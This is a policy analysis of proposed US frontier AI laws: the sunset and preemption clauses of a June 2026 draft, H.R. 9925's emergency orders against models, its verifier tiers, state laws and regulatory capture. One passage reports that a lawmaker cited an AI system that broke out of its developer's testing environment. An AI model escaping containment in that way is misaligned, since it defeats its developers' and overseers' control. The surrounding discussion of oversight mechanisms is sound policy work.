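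The whistleblower protection in section 113 has no end date, but it depends partly on sections that expire. It covers people who report violations of federal AI law. Suppose an engineer discovers in the fourth year that her employer has abandoned its risk framework. If section 111 had lapsed, abandoning the framework would no longer violate that section, so she might not be protected for reporting it.

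The duty to keep records has a similar flaw. A developer would have to keep the full text of a redacted document for five years, but the section that imposes this duty would last only three. A company that published a redacted framework one year after enactment could destroy the original two years later. A general federal statute preserves penalties for violations committed before a temporary law expires, so the government could still pursue a developer that had hidden an incident, although some of the evidence might be gone.

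### The day after the deadline

Because each section has its own end date, Congress could renew either the duties or the preemption without the other. The table is based on the assumption that renewing the duties includes renewing the federal office that administers them.

| What Congress renews | Federal duties on developers | Displaced state laws |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | Continue | Remain unenforceable |
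| Only the duties | Continue | Revive and apply alongside the federal duties |
| Only the preemption | End | Remain unenforceable |
| Nothing | End | Revive, unless the state has repealed them |

The draft's sunset clause has no rule for reviving state laws, but states probably wouldn't have to pass them again. Federal preemption stops a state from enforcing a law but doesn't remove it from the state's statute book. In a similar case in 1886, the Supreme Court held that a state insolvency law took effect again, without re-enactment, after Congress repealed the national bankruptcy law that had suspended it.

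Laws that states passed during the three years would be easier to challenge, because the draft also forbids states to "establish" them. A company could argue that such a law was void from the start. The state could remove the doubt by passing the law again after the preemption ended, but that would take time and another majority vote.

A revived state law also wouldn't recover the audits and incident reports missed while it was not in force. If the draft had become law on 1 January 2027, Illinois could not have required any audits until 2030, even though its audit duty begins in January 2028. California would have had a three-year gap in its own incident records. States could fill part of this gap, because the draft lets their attorneys general opt in to receive the federal incident and audit reports.

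If Congress renewed only the preemption, developers would be free of the federal duties and of any state law aimed at how they build models. A legislator who wanted this result could support extending section 121 and let the rest expire, without having to repeal any safety rules. The drafters could have prevented this by making the preemption last only as long as the duties.

Full expiry is less one-sided, because developers would lose their protection from state laws on the same day that their federal duties ended. Companies would have a reason to accept some continued federal duties to keep the rules uniform across states, and groups that want supervision would have a reason to negotiate because they would otherwise lose the federal audits. The negotiation would be more balanced than one over renewing a safety rule on its own, where a company that dislikes the rule can wait for it to lapse.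 But the balance depends on states keeping laws that developers would rather avoid.

### Three years of preemption, two years of audits

The limit on states would begin at enactment, while large developers would have up to a year to publish their frameworks and hire their first auditors. If the draft had taken effect on 1 January 2027, states would have lost their power over model development that day, but the main federal duties would not have applied until 1 January 2028. Those duties would have applied for two of the three years in which states were blocked.

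Congress would then have had little evidence when deciding whether to renew the sections. The federal office would have had to send it annual reports from 1 January 2028. The first would have been due on the same day as the developers' frameworks, and the third on the day the sections expired, so only the January 2029 report could have covered audits and still left Congress time to act. With audits every six months, that report would have drawn on two rounds at most, and fewer if licensing the auditors took longer than planned.

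The reports would also have covered only part of what Congress needed to know. The director would have had to describe incidents, suggest better definitions and identify gaps in the office's legal powers. The reporting duties did not include measuring how much the preemption had saved companies or identifying which state protections it had prevented. Because no state could have regulated development, Congress would also have had no current state experience to compare with the federal system.

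The draft's preemption also covers more companies than its federal duties do. The preemption applies to laws on any AI model, but the duties apply only to developers of frontier models with more than $50 million in revenue. Suppose a well-funded startup with $20 million in revenue trains a model above the 10^26 threshold. Under California's SB 53, it must publish a report on the model and report serious incidents, because those duties have no revenue minimum. Under the draft, it would have neither duty at the federal level, and it could argue that California's duties no longer applied.

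### The date that H.R. 9925 dropped

Obernolte and Trahan introduced H.R. 9925 on 23 July. According to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), the bill grew out of the June draft. But the bill does not include the three-year clauses.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets no end date for its duties on transparency, audits and incident reports, or for section 9, which preempts state laws. The only government restrictions on developers that lapse automatically are emergency orders against particular models. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section* (2026) describes section 9 as matching preemption to the subjects the federal act covers, and mentions no three-year limit.

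Press reports have continued to refer to the June draft's three-year preemption clause. In September, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) described the clause in the present tense alongside the FRONTIER Act. On 2 December, Keith reported criticism of a three-year provision "in the proposed Frontier AI Act", but that provision comes from the June draft. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the introduced version as the latest text, and preemption under that version would last until Congress changed it.

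The sponsors had in effect made the preemption narrower but permanent. The June draft would have preempted any state law specifically regulating the development of AI models. Saxena reports that Trahan's office named two California laws it would affect: AB 2013, which makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and parts of SB 942, on marking AI-generated content. The preemption in H.R. 9925 covers only transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, all tied to catastrophic risk. AB 2013 would probably survive, because its summaries have little to do with catastrophic risk.

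H.R. 9925 is the greater threat, though, to the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. The laws' main duties fall within those three subjects, so the states could lose them indefinitely. The bill leaves alone general laws, most rules on how people use AI, protections for minors and a state's own purchases.

Its use of the word "new" is also open to dispute. States may not "adopt or enforce" a law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on developers in the three subjects. A developer could argue that "new" means anything beyond the federal duties. A state could reply that a duty it enacted in 2025 isn't new in 2027. The ban on enforcement supports the developer's reading, because it would have little purpose if it applied only to laws that states had yet to pass, but a court would have to decide.

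H.R. 9925 has review clauses instead of an end date. A Commerce Department official would review the rules for developers' frameworks every year and the coverage thresholds every two years. The official could raise the thresholds but not lower them. The official could therefore easily release companies from the law as large training runs become routine, but could not extend it to a dangerous model that more efficient methods made possible to train with fewer than 10^26 operations. Congress would have to pass a new law to cover that model, and states could not cover it with their own catastrophic-risk rules.

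### The case against a three-year freeze

On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter opposing the draft's preemption clause. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) quotes their warning that the technology industry "will almost certainly weaponize such a provision in court".

They had reason to worry, because the line between developing a model and deploying it isn't clear. Suppose a state forbids chatbots to encourage self-harm. The law concerns what a deployed product does, so the draft would leave it in force. But if a company could comply only by retraining its model, it might argue that the law regulated development. A lawsuit could take up much of the three years, and the state might be unable to enforce its law in the meantime.

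Accounts differed even on whether the draft would override state frontier laws. According to Saxena, Trahan's office expected the laws of California, New York and Illinois to be "federalized", but the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that the draft would not override such laws. The draft's text supports the office's view for duties that apply while a company is building a model, but is less clear about a report that a company must publish when it releases a model.

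One of the letter's signers was Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican who once worked for Google. His bill, HB 286, would have required large frontier developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. It passed a House committee without dissent. In February a White House office wrote to a Senate leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which then died in the Utah Senate.

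Fiefia told a panel in December that the three-year provision could stop states from responding to new risks. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said. Recent history supports him. Less than three years before the draft appeared, no model on the market had crossed the 10^26 threshold that three states now use.

His remark, though, is an argument against blocking the states, not against end dates. If three years is too long for a temporary block, the open-ended block in H.R. 9925 is worse. The same reasoning suggests that legislators should revisit developers' duties within three years, as the draft would have required.

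Keith reports that Fiefia would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government and let states handle children's safety, deepfakes and fraud. H.R. 9925 would divide responsibility in a fairly similar way. But HB 286 also covered catastrophic risk, and the federal bill would bar much of it. Fiefia defends such state bills partly as experiments Congress can learn from, so he may see them as a stopgap until Congress acts.

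Other critics objected to replacing state rules with federal ones. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project told the Washington Examiner that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and his fellow co-chairs of a House commission on AI said the draft could not serve as a basis for productive dialogue, according to Hendrix. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but thought its sweeping preemption would make it do more harm than good.

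### What the sponsors and the industry reply

The sponsors mainly argue that the country needs one set of rules. The draft's findings describe AI development as important to the national economy and international competitiveness, and as requiring uniform federal oversight. A developer trains a model once and offers it everywhere, so the strictest state can in practice set the rules for the others.

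Obernolte and Trahan also presented the draft as a starting point and asked for criticism. In a joint article quoted in DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), they wrote that policy on AI "can only be built to last if it's written by both parties". A three-year term can help the two parties agree, because a Democrat who dislikes preemption and a Republican who dislikes new duties each concede less if both provisions will end.

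Matt Schruers, who heads the trade group CCIA, said on the panel with Fiefia that preemption "for its own sake is not really an objective". He wants a consistent national standard. He said states may define AI products differently and their rules can conflict. For example, some online safety laws require companies to check users' ages, while other rules restrict the information needed to do so. Smaller businesses would find such conflicts hardest to manage, and some might withdraw from a state.

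His example is persuasive for online services but less so for frontier developers. The frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois are so similar that a company can mostly satisfy all three by following the strictest rule. The case for uniformity would be stronger if more states passed frontier laws and their requirements began to conflict.

A three-year term would also give the industry less certainty than it wants. A company planning a data centre or a testing programme for ten years would know the rules for only the first three. The permanent preemption in H.R. 9925 addresses that complaint, and its narrower scope won over some who had doubts about the draft. In endorsements collected by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser, who had been concerned about the first version, praised the bill's "narrower preemption" and strong audit provisions. CCIA was not among the nine organisations that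 Trahan's office quoted in support.

### Trahan's move toward a federal floor

On 19 November, after Democrats had won both chambers of the next Congress, Trahan published a summary of a revised H.R. 9925. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the revised bill would keep state laws that protect people more than the federal act does, and displace weaker ones, "to create a federal floor". Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. The revised bill would also require more incident reporting, and would require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement.

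An end date on preemption is less important if the federal rule is a floor, because states can add stricter rules whenever the technology changes. A ceiling would prevent them from doing so until it expired or Congress raised it. An outdated floor would still cost companies money.

It can be difficult to decide which law protects people more, because the same law may be stricter on one point and weaker on another. California gives a developer 15 days to report an incident, and its definition leaves out the theft of a model's weights if nobody has been harmed. H.R. 9925 as introduced allows 72 hours and includes such thefts, so California's reporting rule is weaker. But suppose a company earns $600 million a year and has spent $700 million on AI development over three years. California requires it to publish a risk framework. H.R. 9925 does not, because its framework requirement applies only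 to developers that have spent at least $1 billion.

A court could compare the laws duty by duty, which would leave the company with California's framework and the federal reporting deadline. It could also compare them as a whole, which would be simpler for the company but would require the judge to weigh a faster report against a published framework. Trahan had not released the revised bill's text by late November, so it wasn't clear which method she intended. The available accounts of her summary also don't mention an end date.

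Alan Butler, who heads the privacy group EPIC, wants Congress to find the strongest state protections and match them. Courts could then resolve any direct conflicts under ordinary rules, and most states would have less reason to go further. But companies could still face 50 different sets of stricter rules. Broadband Breakfast asks whether the industry group CCIA would accept a federal minimum, since it might leave companies with the same differing state laws they face now.

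Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, accepts that federal rules could displace state ones once Congress sets a reasonable standard. But he would reject a bill that barred states from going beyond the federal standard, and he is drafting a testing and disclosure bill that sets a minimum standard. H.R. 9925 will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. If it lapses, its sponsors would have to introduce it again.

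### Other American end dates

The ten-year moratorium that the Senate removed from a budget bill in July 2025 would also have put a time limit on federal preemption, but it would have imposed no federal safety duties in return. The version the House passed that May would have barred states from enforcing most laws that specifically regulated AI models, AI systems or automated decisions. States could still have passed such laws during the moratorium and begun enforcing them in the eleventh year.

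In the Senate, Ted Cruz of Texas led the effort, and his version tied the restriction to federal broadband money. Shortly before the vote, he and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee negotiated a five-year version with more exceptions, but she withdrew her support. Shortening the term did not save the restriction, which the Senate rejected 99 to 1. The vote is strong evidence against that proposal but weaker evidence about preemption in general, because some senators who opposed the proposal would accept preemption combined with federal protections. *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation* (Lennett, 2026) describes a bill Blackburn later proposed that combined preemption with protections for children, creators and conservative speech.

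Dean Ball, the former White House adviser, published a draft statute in autumn 2025 that proposed a similar exchange. The largest developers would have had to disclose how they manage risk, and for three years states could not have applied several kinds of AI law, including rules on algorithmic pricing and discrimination. The June draft also paired transparency with preemption of similar length, but it would have blocked state laws based on whether they regulated the development of models.

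The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would create a government testing programme that ends after seven years unless Congress renews it. The Department of Energy would test advanced AI systems for dangers such as loss of control. Developers would have to take part before deploying their systems, and any that deployed a system without doing so would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day. Within about a year, the department would also have to give Congress a plan for permanent federal oversight, so the drafters evidently intended the programme as a step toward it.

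If nobody renewed that programme, developers would no longer have to submit their models. Cruz's SANDBOX Act, also from September 2025, has the opposite default. It would let a company apply for a waiver from a federal regulation that hinders an AI product. Each waiver would last two years, and the company could renew it up to four times, for a maximum of ten years. When the waiver ended, the regulation would apply to the company again.

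The company would therefore have to justify its exemption repeatedly, while the rule stayed in force for its competitors. This could produce useful evidence, because officials could compare companies with and without waivers. The comparison would be imperfect, since the companies most confident of their safety might be the most likely to apply. A ten-year exemption could also come to seem permanent to a company that had built its business around it.

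Utah has had to decide whether to renew an AI programme. Its 2024 AI law created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and a "learning laboratory", through which companies can get temporary relief from state rules while they test a product. Legislators gave the programme a repeal date of 1 May 2025, a year after it began. In March 2025 they extended it to July 2027, and in the same session they narrowed the law's separate duty to tell consumers when they are dealing with generative AI.

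Because of the first repeal date, the legislature reconsidered the programme quickly, but too early to learn much about its results. The law also shows how one bill can depend on another's end date. Fiefia's HB 286 would have sent developers' incident reports to the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. If the legislature had passed HB 286 and then let the office expire in 2027, developers would have been required to report to an office that no longer existed.

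| Bill or law | What ends | When | What follows without renewal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act draft | Developers' duties, preemption and the federal AI office | 3 years | State laws revive without the federal duties |
| H.R. 9925, as introduced | Neither the duties nor the preemption | No date | Both continue |
| Moratorium in the 2025 budget bill | Ban on enforcing state AI laws | 10 years | States can enforce their laws |
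| Ball's draft statute | Block on several kinds of state AI law | 3 years | States can apply such laws |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Federal evaluation programme | 7 years | Developers no longer submit models for testing |
| SANDBOX Act | A company's waiver | 2 years, renewable up to 10 | The regulation applies to the company again |
| Utah's 2024 law | State AI programme | 2025, extended to 2027 | The office and its laboratory close |

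### Changing the rules without an end date

The European Union has postponed some duties under its AI Act. The rules for high-risk systems, such as software that helps employers choose whom to hire, were originally to apply from August 2026, or from August 2027 for AI in certain regulated products. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 moved these dates to December 2027 and August 2028. The duties will apply from the new dates without a further vote.

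Companies gained 16 months in the first case and 12 in the second. The delays gave the EU more time to finish the technical standards that companies need to follow, but also postponed by the same amount any experience of how the rules work. A sunset clause can at least give legislators a period of enforcement to study before they decide whether to renew a rule, whereas a rule that hasn't taken effect provides evidence mainly about the cost of preparing for it.

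Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act before it took effect. The Act would have required developers and users of high-risk systems to guard against discrimination. Legislators first postponed it from February to June 2026. The AI company xAI and the US Justice Department sued over the law, but the state rewrote it before any court had ruled. On 14 May 2026, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on giving people notice. Broadband Breakfast quotes EPIC's complaint that the new law removes "many important safety and testing requirements".

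Colorado's legislature reconsidered the law without a sunset clause, under pressure from companies, the federal government and the approaching start date. Supporters had to defend the original duties without any example of a company that had followed them or a consumer they had protected. Opponents had no enforcement record either, but they could point to expected costs and pending lawsuits.

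## Emergency orders under the proposed FRONTIER Act

Every emergency order under H.R. 9925 would expire, although developers' ordinary duties would have no end date. Section 8 of the bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Secretary would have to justify each order when issuing it and whenever it came up for renewal.

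### What developers have to show before any emergency

The bill sorts developers into three tiers, and each tier also has the duties of the tiers above it in this table:

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new model and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
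| Large | Developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the past 36 months | Publish and follow a risk framework, hire an auditor every year and register |
| Very large | Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending over the same period | Retain a licensed independent verification organization |

None of these duties requires a developer to prove that a model is safe before releasing it. In the first two tiers, the developer describes its own risks and precautions. An auditor checks each year whether a large developer has followed its framework, not whether the framework is good enough. If the government sues over a false statement in a model report, it must show that the developer made the statement knowingly.

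In the top tier, the verification organization judges whether the developer has reached "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines these as precautions good enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. Suppose a model has expected benefits of $20 billion and a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected loss is $10 billion, so the model passes. If the chance were 3%, the expected loss would be $30 billion and the model would fail.

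A model can pass this test even if its developer omits a precaution that would be worth its cost. If a $1 billion safeguard would cut the expected loss from $10 billion to $2 billion, the developer should adopt it, but the model passes without it. The test also permits high risks when a model is very useful. A model with $200 billion in benefits could pass despite a 19% chance of the same catastrophe.

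The verifier reports to the Commerce Department and the developer at least every six months. The developer then has 14 days to explain how it will make any recommended corrections, and the verifier has seven more days to say whether the plan is enough. Even if the verifier isn't satisfied, the developer can keep the model on the market. The bill sets penalties of up to $1 million a day for failures such as denying the verifier access or not answering its reports, but no express penalty for leaving a fault uncorrected. Regulations might require corrections, but the bill's wording on this is unclear.

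The verifier also has a burden of proof. If a model it has assessed falls short of the acceptable level, the department must revoke the verifier's licence unless the verifier can show that it identified the fault and recommended an adequate correction, and that the developer failed to make the correction.

### From a referral to a provisional order

Suppose a very large developer sells a chatbot with filters that block dangerous questions about biology. Its verifier finds an easy way around the filters and concludes that amateurs could get expert help in making a pathogen. If the verifier determines that the chatbot fails the benefit test in a way that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the case to the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary doesn't have to act on the referral, and can act without one.

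On 5 March the Secretary serves a provisional order on the developer. The Secretary needs only a preliminary determination that the risk exists to do this, and no technical assessment. Normally the Secretary must first give the developer notice, a hearing of some kind and a chance to fix the problem. The Secretary can skip these steps if the danger is too urgent for them, but must explain why in writing.

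The order takes effect immediately. It could shut down the whole chatbot or block only certain users or uses. Unless it says otherwise, it also covers modified copies and any later model whose training relies substantially on the chatbot's outputs. Violations can carry penalties of up to $10 million a day, and wilful violations can carry up to ten years in prison. But the order binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act with them. If the developer had published the model's weights, a stranger who had already downloaded them could keep using the model.

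The Secretary's test, unlike the verifier's, omits benefits. The Secretary could therefore suspend a model whose expected benefits outweighed its risks, if those risks were catastrophic and imminent.

The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk of a disaster above a threshold like the one in California's SB 53. Under a literal reading, a risk can be present today even if the disaster is years away, so the Secretary could act against any model that already carries a material risk. A developer would argue that "imminent" means the disaster itself must be close. A court would probably have to settle the question, because the Supreme Court told judges in 2024 to interpret ambiguous terms themselves instead of deferring to an agency's reading.

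### The hearing and the 135-day limit

The developer has ten days, until 15 March, to request an expedited hearing. If it waits until the last day, the Secretary must hold the hearing and decide by 14 April. The provisional order expires on 19 April, 45 days after it began. A final order issued that day would last 90 days, until 18 July. Together the two orders can restrict the model for at most 135 days without a renewal.

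A developer can shorten this limit by requesting the hearing sooner, because the provisional order also expires seven days after the hearing decision. If the developer applies on 6 March, the Secretary must decide by 5 April and the provisional order ends by 12 April, which reduces the limit to 128 days. If the developer never applies, the Secretary can issue the final order once the ten days have passed, and the restriction could then end after about 100 days.

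At the hearing, the Secretary has the burden of showing that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The bill doesn't define that phrase. The summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says the Secretary must justify the order but doesn't give the standard. Federal procurement rules use the same phrase for suspending a contractor suspected of misconduct. There it means enough information to support a reasonable belief, and in 1972 the federal appeals court in Washington compared it to the probable cause needed for an arrest. If judges adopted that meaning, the Secretary could meet the burden with evidence well short of "more likely than not".

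The Secretary also has to prove only a risk, not that a disaster will happen. Suppose tests show almost conclusively that the chatbot creates a 2% chance of an attack that would kill thousands of people. The Secretary could then prove the risk, even though the attack probably won't happen. The bill doesn't give a number for how high a risk must be to count as "material", so it is unclear whether 2% would qualify.

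A more serious problem for the developer is that the Secretary, who bears the burden of proof, also decides whether it has been met. A hearing officer may conduct the hearing, but the Secretary chooses the officer. The bill also permits a final order after any hearing decision, without expressly requiring that the decision favour the Secretary. However, a court would probably reject a final order based on evidence that the Secretary had just found inadequate.

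A final order requires a written finding, with facts and reasons, that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. If the Secretary has published methods for assessing such a risk, the finding must include an assessment that uses them. This requirement should make decisions more consistent, but it gives the Secretary a small reason not to publish methods.

### What the courts could do

A developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, but the burden then moves to the developer to show that the order is arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. Under this standard, judges ask whether the official considered the relevant evidence and explained the decision reasonably, not whether they would have made the same decision.

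The Supreme Court held in a 1983 case about nuclear waste that judges should generally defer most to an agency when it makes predictions within its expertise at the frontiers of science. The government would surely cite that case, but a developer could answer that the Commerce Department has much less experience with AI catastrophes than the nuclear regulator had with reactors.

The restriction stays in force during the lawsuit unless the court pauses it. A federal judge can ordinarily pause a government action if the challenger is likely to win and would otherwise suffer irreparable harm. Section 8 instead allows a pause only if the judge determines that the final order is unlawful, which is much harder to show in the first days of a case. If the developer loses and appeals, the order continues until it expires. If the developer wins, the restriction ends unless a court suspends that judgment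 while the government appeals.

The district court must set a schedule within ten days and move as fast as possible, but it has no deadline for a decision. A 90-day order could easily expire before an appeal is over. Courts can sometimes still decide a case after the order expires if the same dispute is likely to recur.

Provisional orders get even less review. Except for constitutional claims, courts cannot review a provisional order until a final order has followed it. The Secretary could therefore stop a product launch for 45 days and let the order lapse, and a court might never decide whether the evidence justified it. A developer that would have earned $20 million a day from the product would lose $900 million in revenue.

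Under the draft bill that Anthropic shared with Congress, the government would instead have to convince a judge before it could stop a model. That would protect a developer from a mistaken order, but leave a dangerous model in use while the judge considers the evidence.

### Using the developer's own evidence

The government could probably meet its burden against the largest developers with evidence from the companies themselves. The department receives the verifier's reports at the same time as the developer and can ask for the unredacted supporting records. It can order an extra assessment at any time to check a finding. It also receives incident reports, regular summaries of the risks from internal use, and the full text of documents that developers redact before publishing under the transparency rules. In the chatbot example, the verifier's test records might be enough.

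The Secretary would have less evidence to support an order against a smaller company. An emergency order can apply to any frontier developer, but only those in the top tier need a verifier, and those in the lowest tier don't need an auditor either. Section 8 itself doesn't empower the Secretary to demand documents or test a model. If a company with $40 million in revenue trained a dangerous model, the Secretary might have to rely on the company's public report, incident reports from the company or the public, and whatever officials could learn by using the model.

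At the hearing, the Secretary must give the developer all the information behind the order. This is much fairer than the government's treatment of Anthropic in summer 2026, when officials gave their evidence verbally, according to Londoño. But section 8 makes no exception for classified intelligence or a competitor's trade secrets. If the best evidence is classified, the Secretary might have to leave it out and defend the order with weaker evidence.

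### Renewals and missed deadlines

The Secretary can renew a final order any number of times, for up to 90 days each time. Each renewal needs a new written finding based on the facts at that time, but the facts don't need to have changed, and the developer doesn't get another hearing. Seven renewals would keep a model off the market for more than two years. If the model's dangerous knowledge remained in its weights and nobody found a reliable safeguard, the Secretary could correctly make the same finding every time.

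A weak standard of proof is easier to defend for a short restriction than for a long one. Suppose a suspension costs society $20 million a day and gives the developer time to remove a fault that might otherwise cause $100 billion of harm. If the repair takes 45 days, the suspension costs $0.9 billion and is worthwhile if the probability of harm is above 0.9%. If it takes a year, the cost is $7.3 billion and the probability must be above 7.3%. The bill, however, requires the same finding for a seventh renewal as for the first final order.

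The expiry date still protects the developer, because an order ends unless the Secretary makes the case for it again every 90 days. A developer can also apply to have an order lifted, and the Secretary must answer within 14 days. But if applying were the only way to end an order, the developer would in practice have to show that the danger had passed.

The government could find it hard to recover from a missed deadline. The Secretary can't renew a final order after it has expired, and can issue a new one only while a provisional order is in force. A second provisional order for substantially the same restriction requires materially different facts. If officials overlooked the 18 July deadline, the developer could put the chatbot back on the market even though the danger hadn't changed, and the Secretary would have no obvious way to stop it. A slow hearing could have the same result, since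 the provisional order expires after 45 days even if the Secretary hasn't reached a decision.

A new incident might count as materially different facts, but that incident might be the disaster the order was meant to prevent. Congress could reduce this danger by automatically extending an order for a few days after a missed deadline, or by letting the Secretary restart the process once on the same facts.

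### Time to repair a model

Whether 90 days is long enough depends on the fault. A developer might repair a broken filter within a week, but retraining a model and testing the result could take months. Suppose retraining the chatbot takes 60 days and a laboratory trial takes another eight weeks, the length of the biology trial by Hong and colleagues. Adding 14 days for the Secretary to consider lifting the order brings the total to 130 days, five short of the two orders' combined limit.

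If the trial ran three weeks late, the Secretary would have to decide whether to renew the order before seeing the results, which both sides need as evidence. The developer wouldn't break the law by missing the date. The bill allows renewals of fewer than 90 days, so it would make sense to renew the order for just long enough to finish the trial.

A hastily written order might also forbid the retraining that would make the model safe, because section 8 covers development and internal use as well as release. The Secretary can avoid this by exempting repair work. Every order must state the conditions for lifting it and describe any corrective action that could remove the danger.

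### The only federal route

Section 8 would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue to block any other restriction that rested substantially on that ground. This might have helped Anthropic when the White House used export controls to limit access to the company's models, if the government's real concern was such a risk.

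But the government could give a different reason, such as keeping American technology from foreign rivals. The exclusivity clause covers only imminent risks, so the government could also describe a risk as serious but not imminent. An agency with authority under another law might then avoid section 8's hearing and time limits by making a weaker claim about the danger. Courts would have to examine the agency's actual reasons.

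The clause also concentrates responsibility in one official. If the Secretary hesitated or missed a renewal, no other federal agency could restrict the model on the same ground. The president could press the Secretary to act or appoint a new one, but would still have to use section 8. The clause doesn't bind states, whose powers would depend on the bill's separate preemption clause.

### Criticism and the November rewrite

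Some critics want the government to be able to act earlier. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed the independent verification model and supports the bill, asked for more tools to make companies close gaps in their precautions before a catastrophe is imminent. *Congress moves at tech pace* similarly objects that the government would see a lot but could act only on large events. Three of the bill's four kinds of critical safety incident require no harm. The theft of a model's weights, for example, triggers a report but doesn't by itself justify an emergency order.

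According to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, when the sponsors introduced the bill, Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, mentioned an AI system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week. Under the bill, the developer would probably have had to report this as a loss of control. To restrict the model, the Secretary would also have had to find an imminent catastrophic risk.

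A high threshold makes sense because a power to suspend models over lesser faults could become a licensing system. But the government could have a milder power for the earlier stage. If a verifier found a serious fault and the developer refused to correct it, the department could seek a fine while the model stayed on the market. The verifier's judgement would then have consequences without officials having to prove that a catastrophe was close.

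Other responses combined praise with requests for changes, including *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026) by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. Daniel Parshall of the Canary Institute for AI Policy was more enthusiastic. In a statement collected by Capitol Releases, he praised the sponsors for adding "new teeth" in the seven weeks since their June draft. Lau and colleagues report that in November the business group Leadership Now Project called for government authority to halt catastrophically risky models.

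Trahan said in her 19 November announcement, carried by Targeted News Service, that the full text of her rewritten bill would follow. Neither Lau and colleagues nor Broadband Breakfast mentions any change to the emergency orders. The wider incident reporting that Trahan plans would give the Secretary more evidence for an order, particularly against developers that have no verifier.

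## How regulatory capture affects rules, audits and renewals

Under the proposed FRONTIER Act, a single official could suspend a model worth billions of dollars to its developer, relying largely on evidence from a verifier that the developer chose and pays. Developers would have strong reasons to influence both the official and the verifier, and just as much reason to influence legislators who are writing a rule or deciding whether to renew it.

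### Why an industry may want regulation

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries usually obtain regulation for themselves, and that it is "designed and operated primarily for" their benefit. This contradicts the common assumption that governments regulate an industry to protect the public from it.

A government can coerce people, which no company can lawfully do. An industry could use this power to get a cash subsidy, but new firms would then enter and share the money. Stigler therefore expected established firms to prefer rules that keep rivals out. One of his examples was American trucking. Carriers needed a federal licence to haul freight between states, and the number of licensed carriers fell for decades while the freight they carried grew enormously. By the late 1960s, truckers were filing more than 5,000 licence applications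 a year.

One industry can also use the state against another. By the early 1930s, railways were losing short-distance freight to trucks, and every state limited truck weights. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with trains. Nationally, Stigler found looser limits where farmers owned more trucks, where longer rail journeys made trucks less of a threat to railways, and where roads were better. The first two patterns suggest that interest groups shaped the limits, but the third could also reflect conscientious officials allowing heavier trucks on better roads.

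Stigler took his explanation of why companies win from the economist Mancur Olson (ProMarket, 2021). A few companies with a lot at stake can organise more easily than millions of consumers who each lose a little. Stigler estimated that American limits on oil imports cost $5 billion a year or more, but this was only about $25 per person, too little to make a typical driver write to Congress.

Stigler's theory explains a lot, but he claimed too much for it, as another article on ProMarket points out. Congress opened the airline industry to new competitors in 1978 and trucking in 1980, although many established companies objected. Stigler noted that small firms have more influence in politics than in the market. In 1959 the smallest oil refiners received import quotas equal to 11.4% of the oil they processed each day, while the largest received 3.8%. Small AI developers may benefit from a similar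 tendency when legislators exempt them from frontier laws.

Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises the economist Sam Peltzman's more moderate view that a rule can protect the public and still favour large companies. Drug testing protects patients, but a big manufacturer can pay for it more easily than a small one, and the Dodd-Frank banking reforms led many smaller banks to leave the business. So a legislator can't judge a rule's effect on safety from its effect on competition, or vice versa.

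### Unlikely allies and profitable threats

Companies often have allies with better motives. Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) named this kind of coalition after two groups that supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales. Lee's *Bootleggers, Baptists, Anger, and Voters* explains that Baptists thought drinking on the Sabbath was wrong, while bootleggers wanted to sell illegal alcohol without competition from shops. The bootleggers' profits alone might not have persuaded a legislature to pass the bans, but the Baptists gave it a respectable reason.

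Yandle was then executive director of the Federal Trade Commission, as he recalls in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*. Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2025) quotes him as saying that industry and labour want "protection from competition, from technological change, and from losses".

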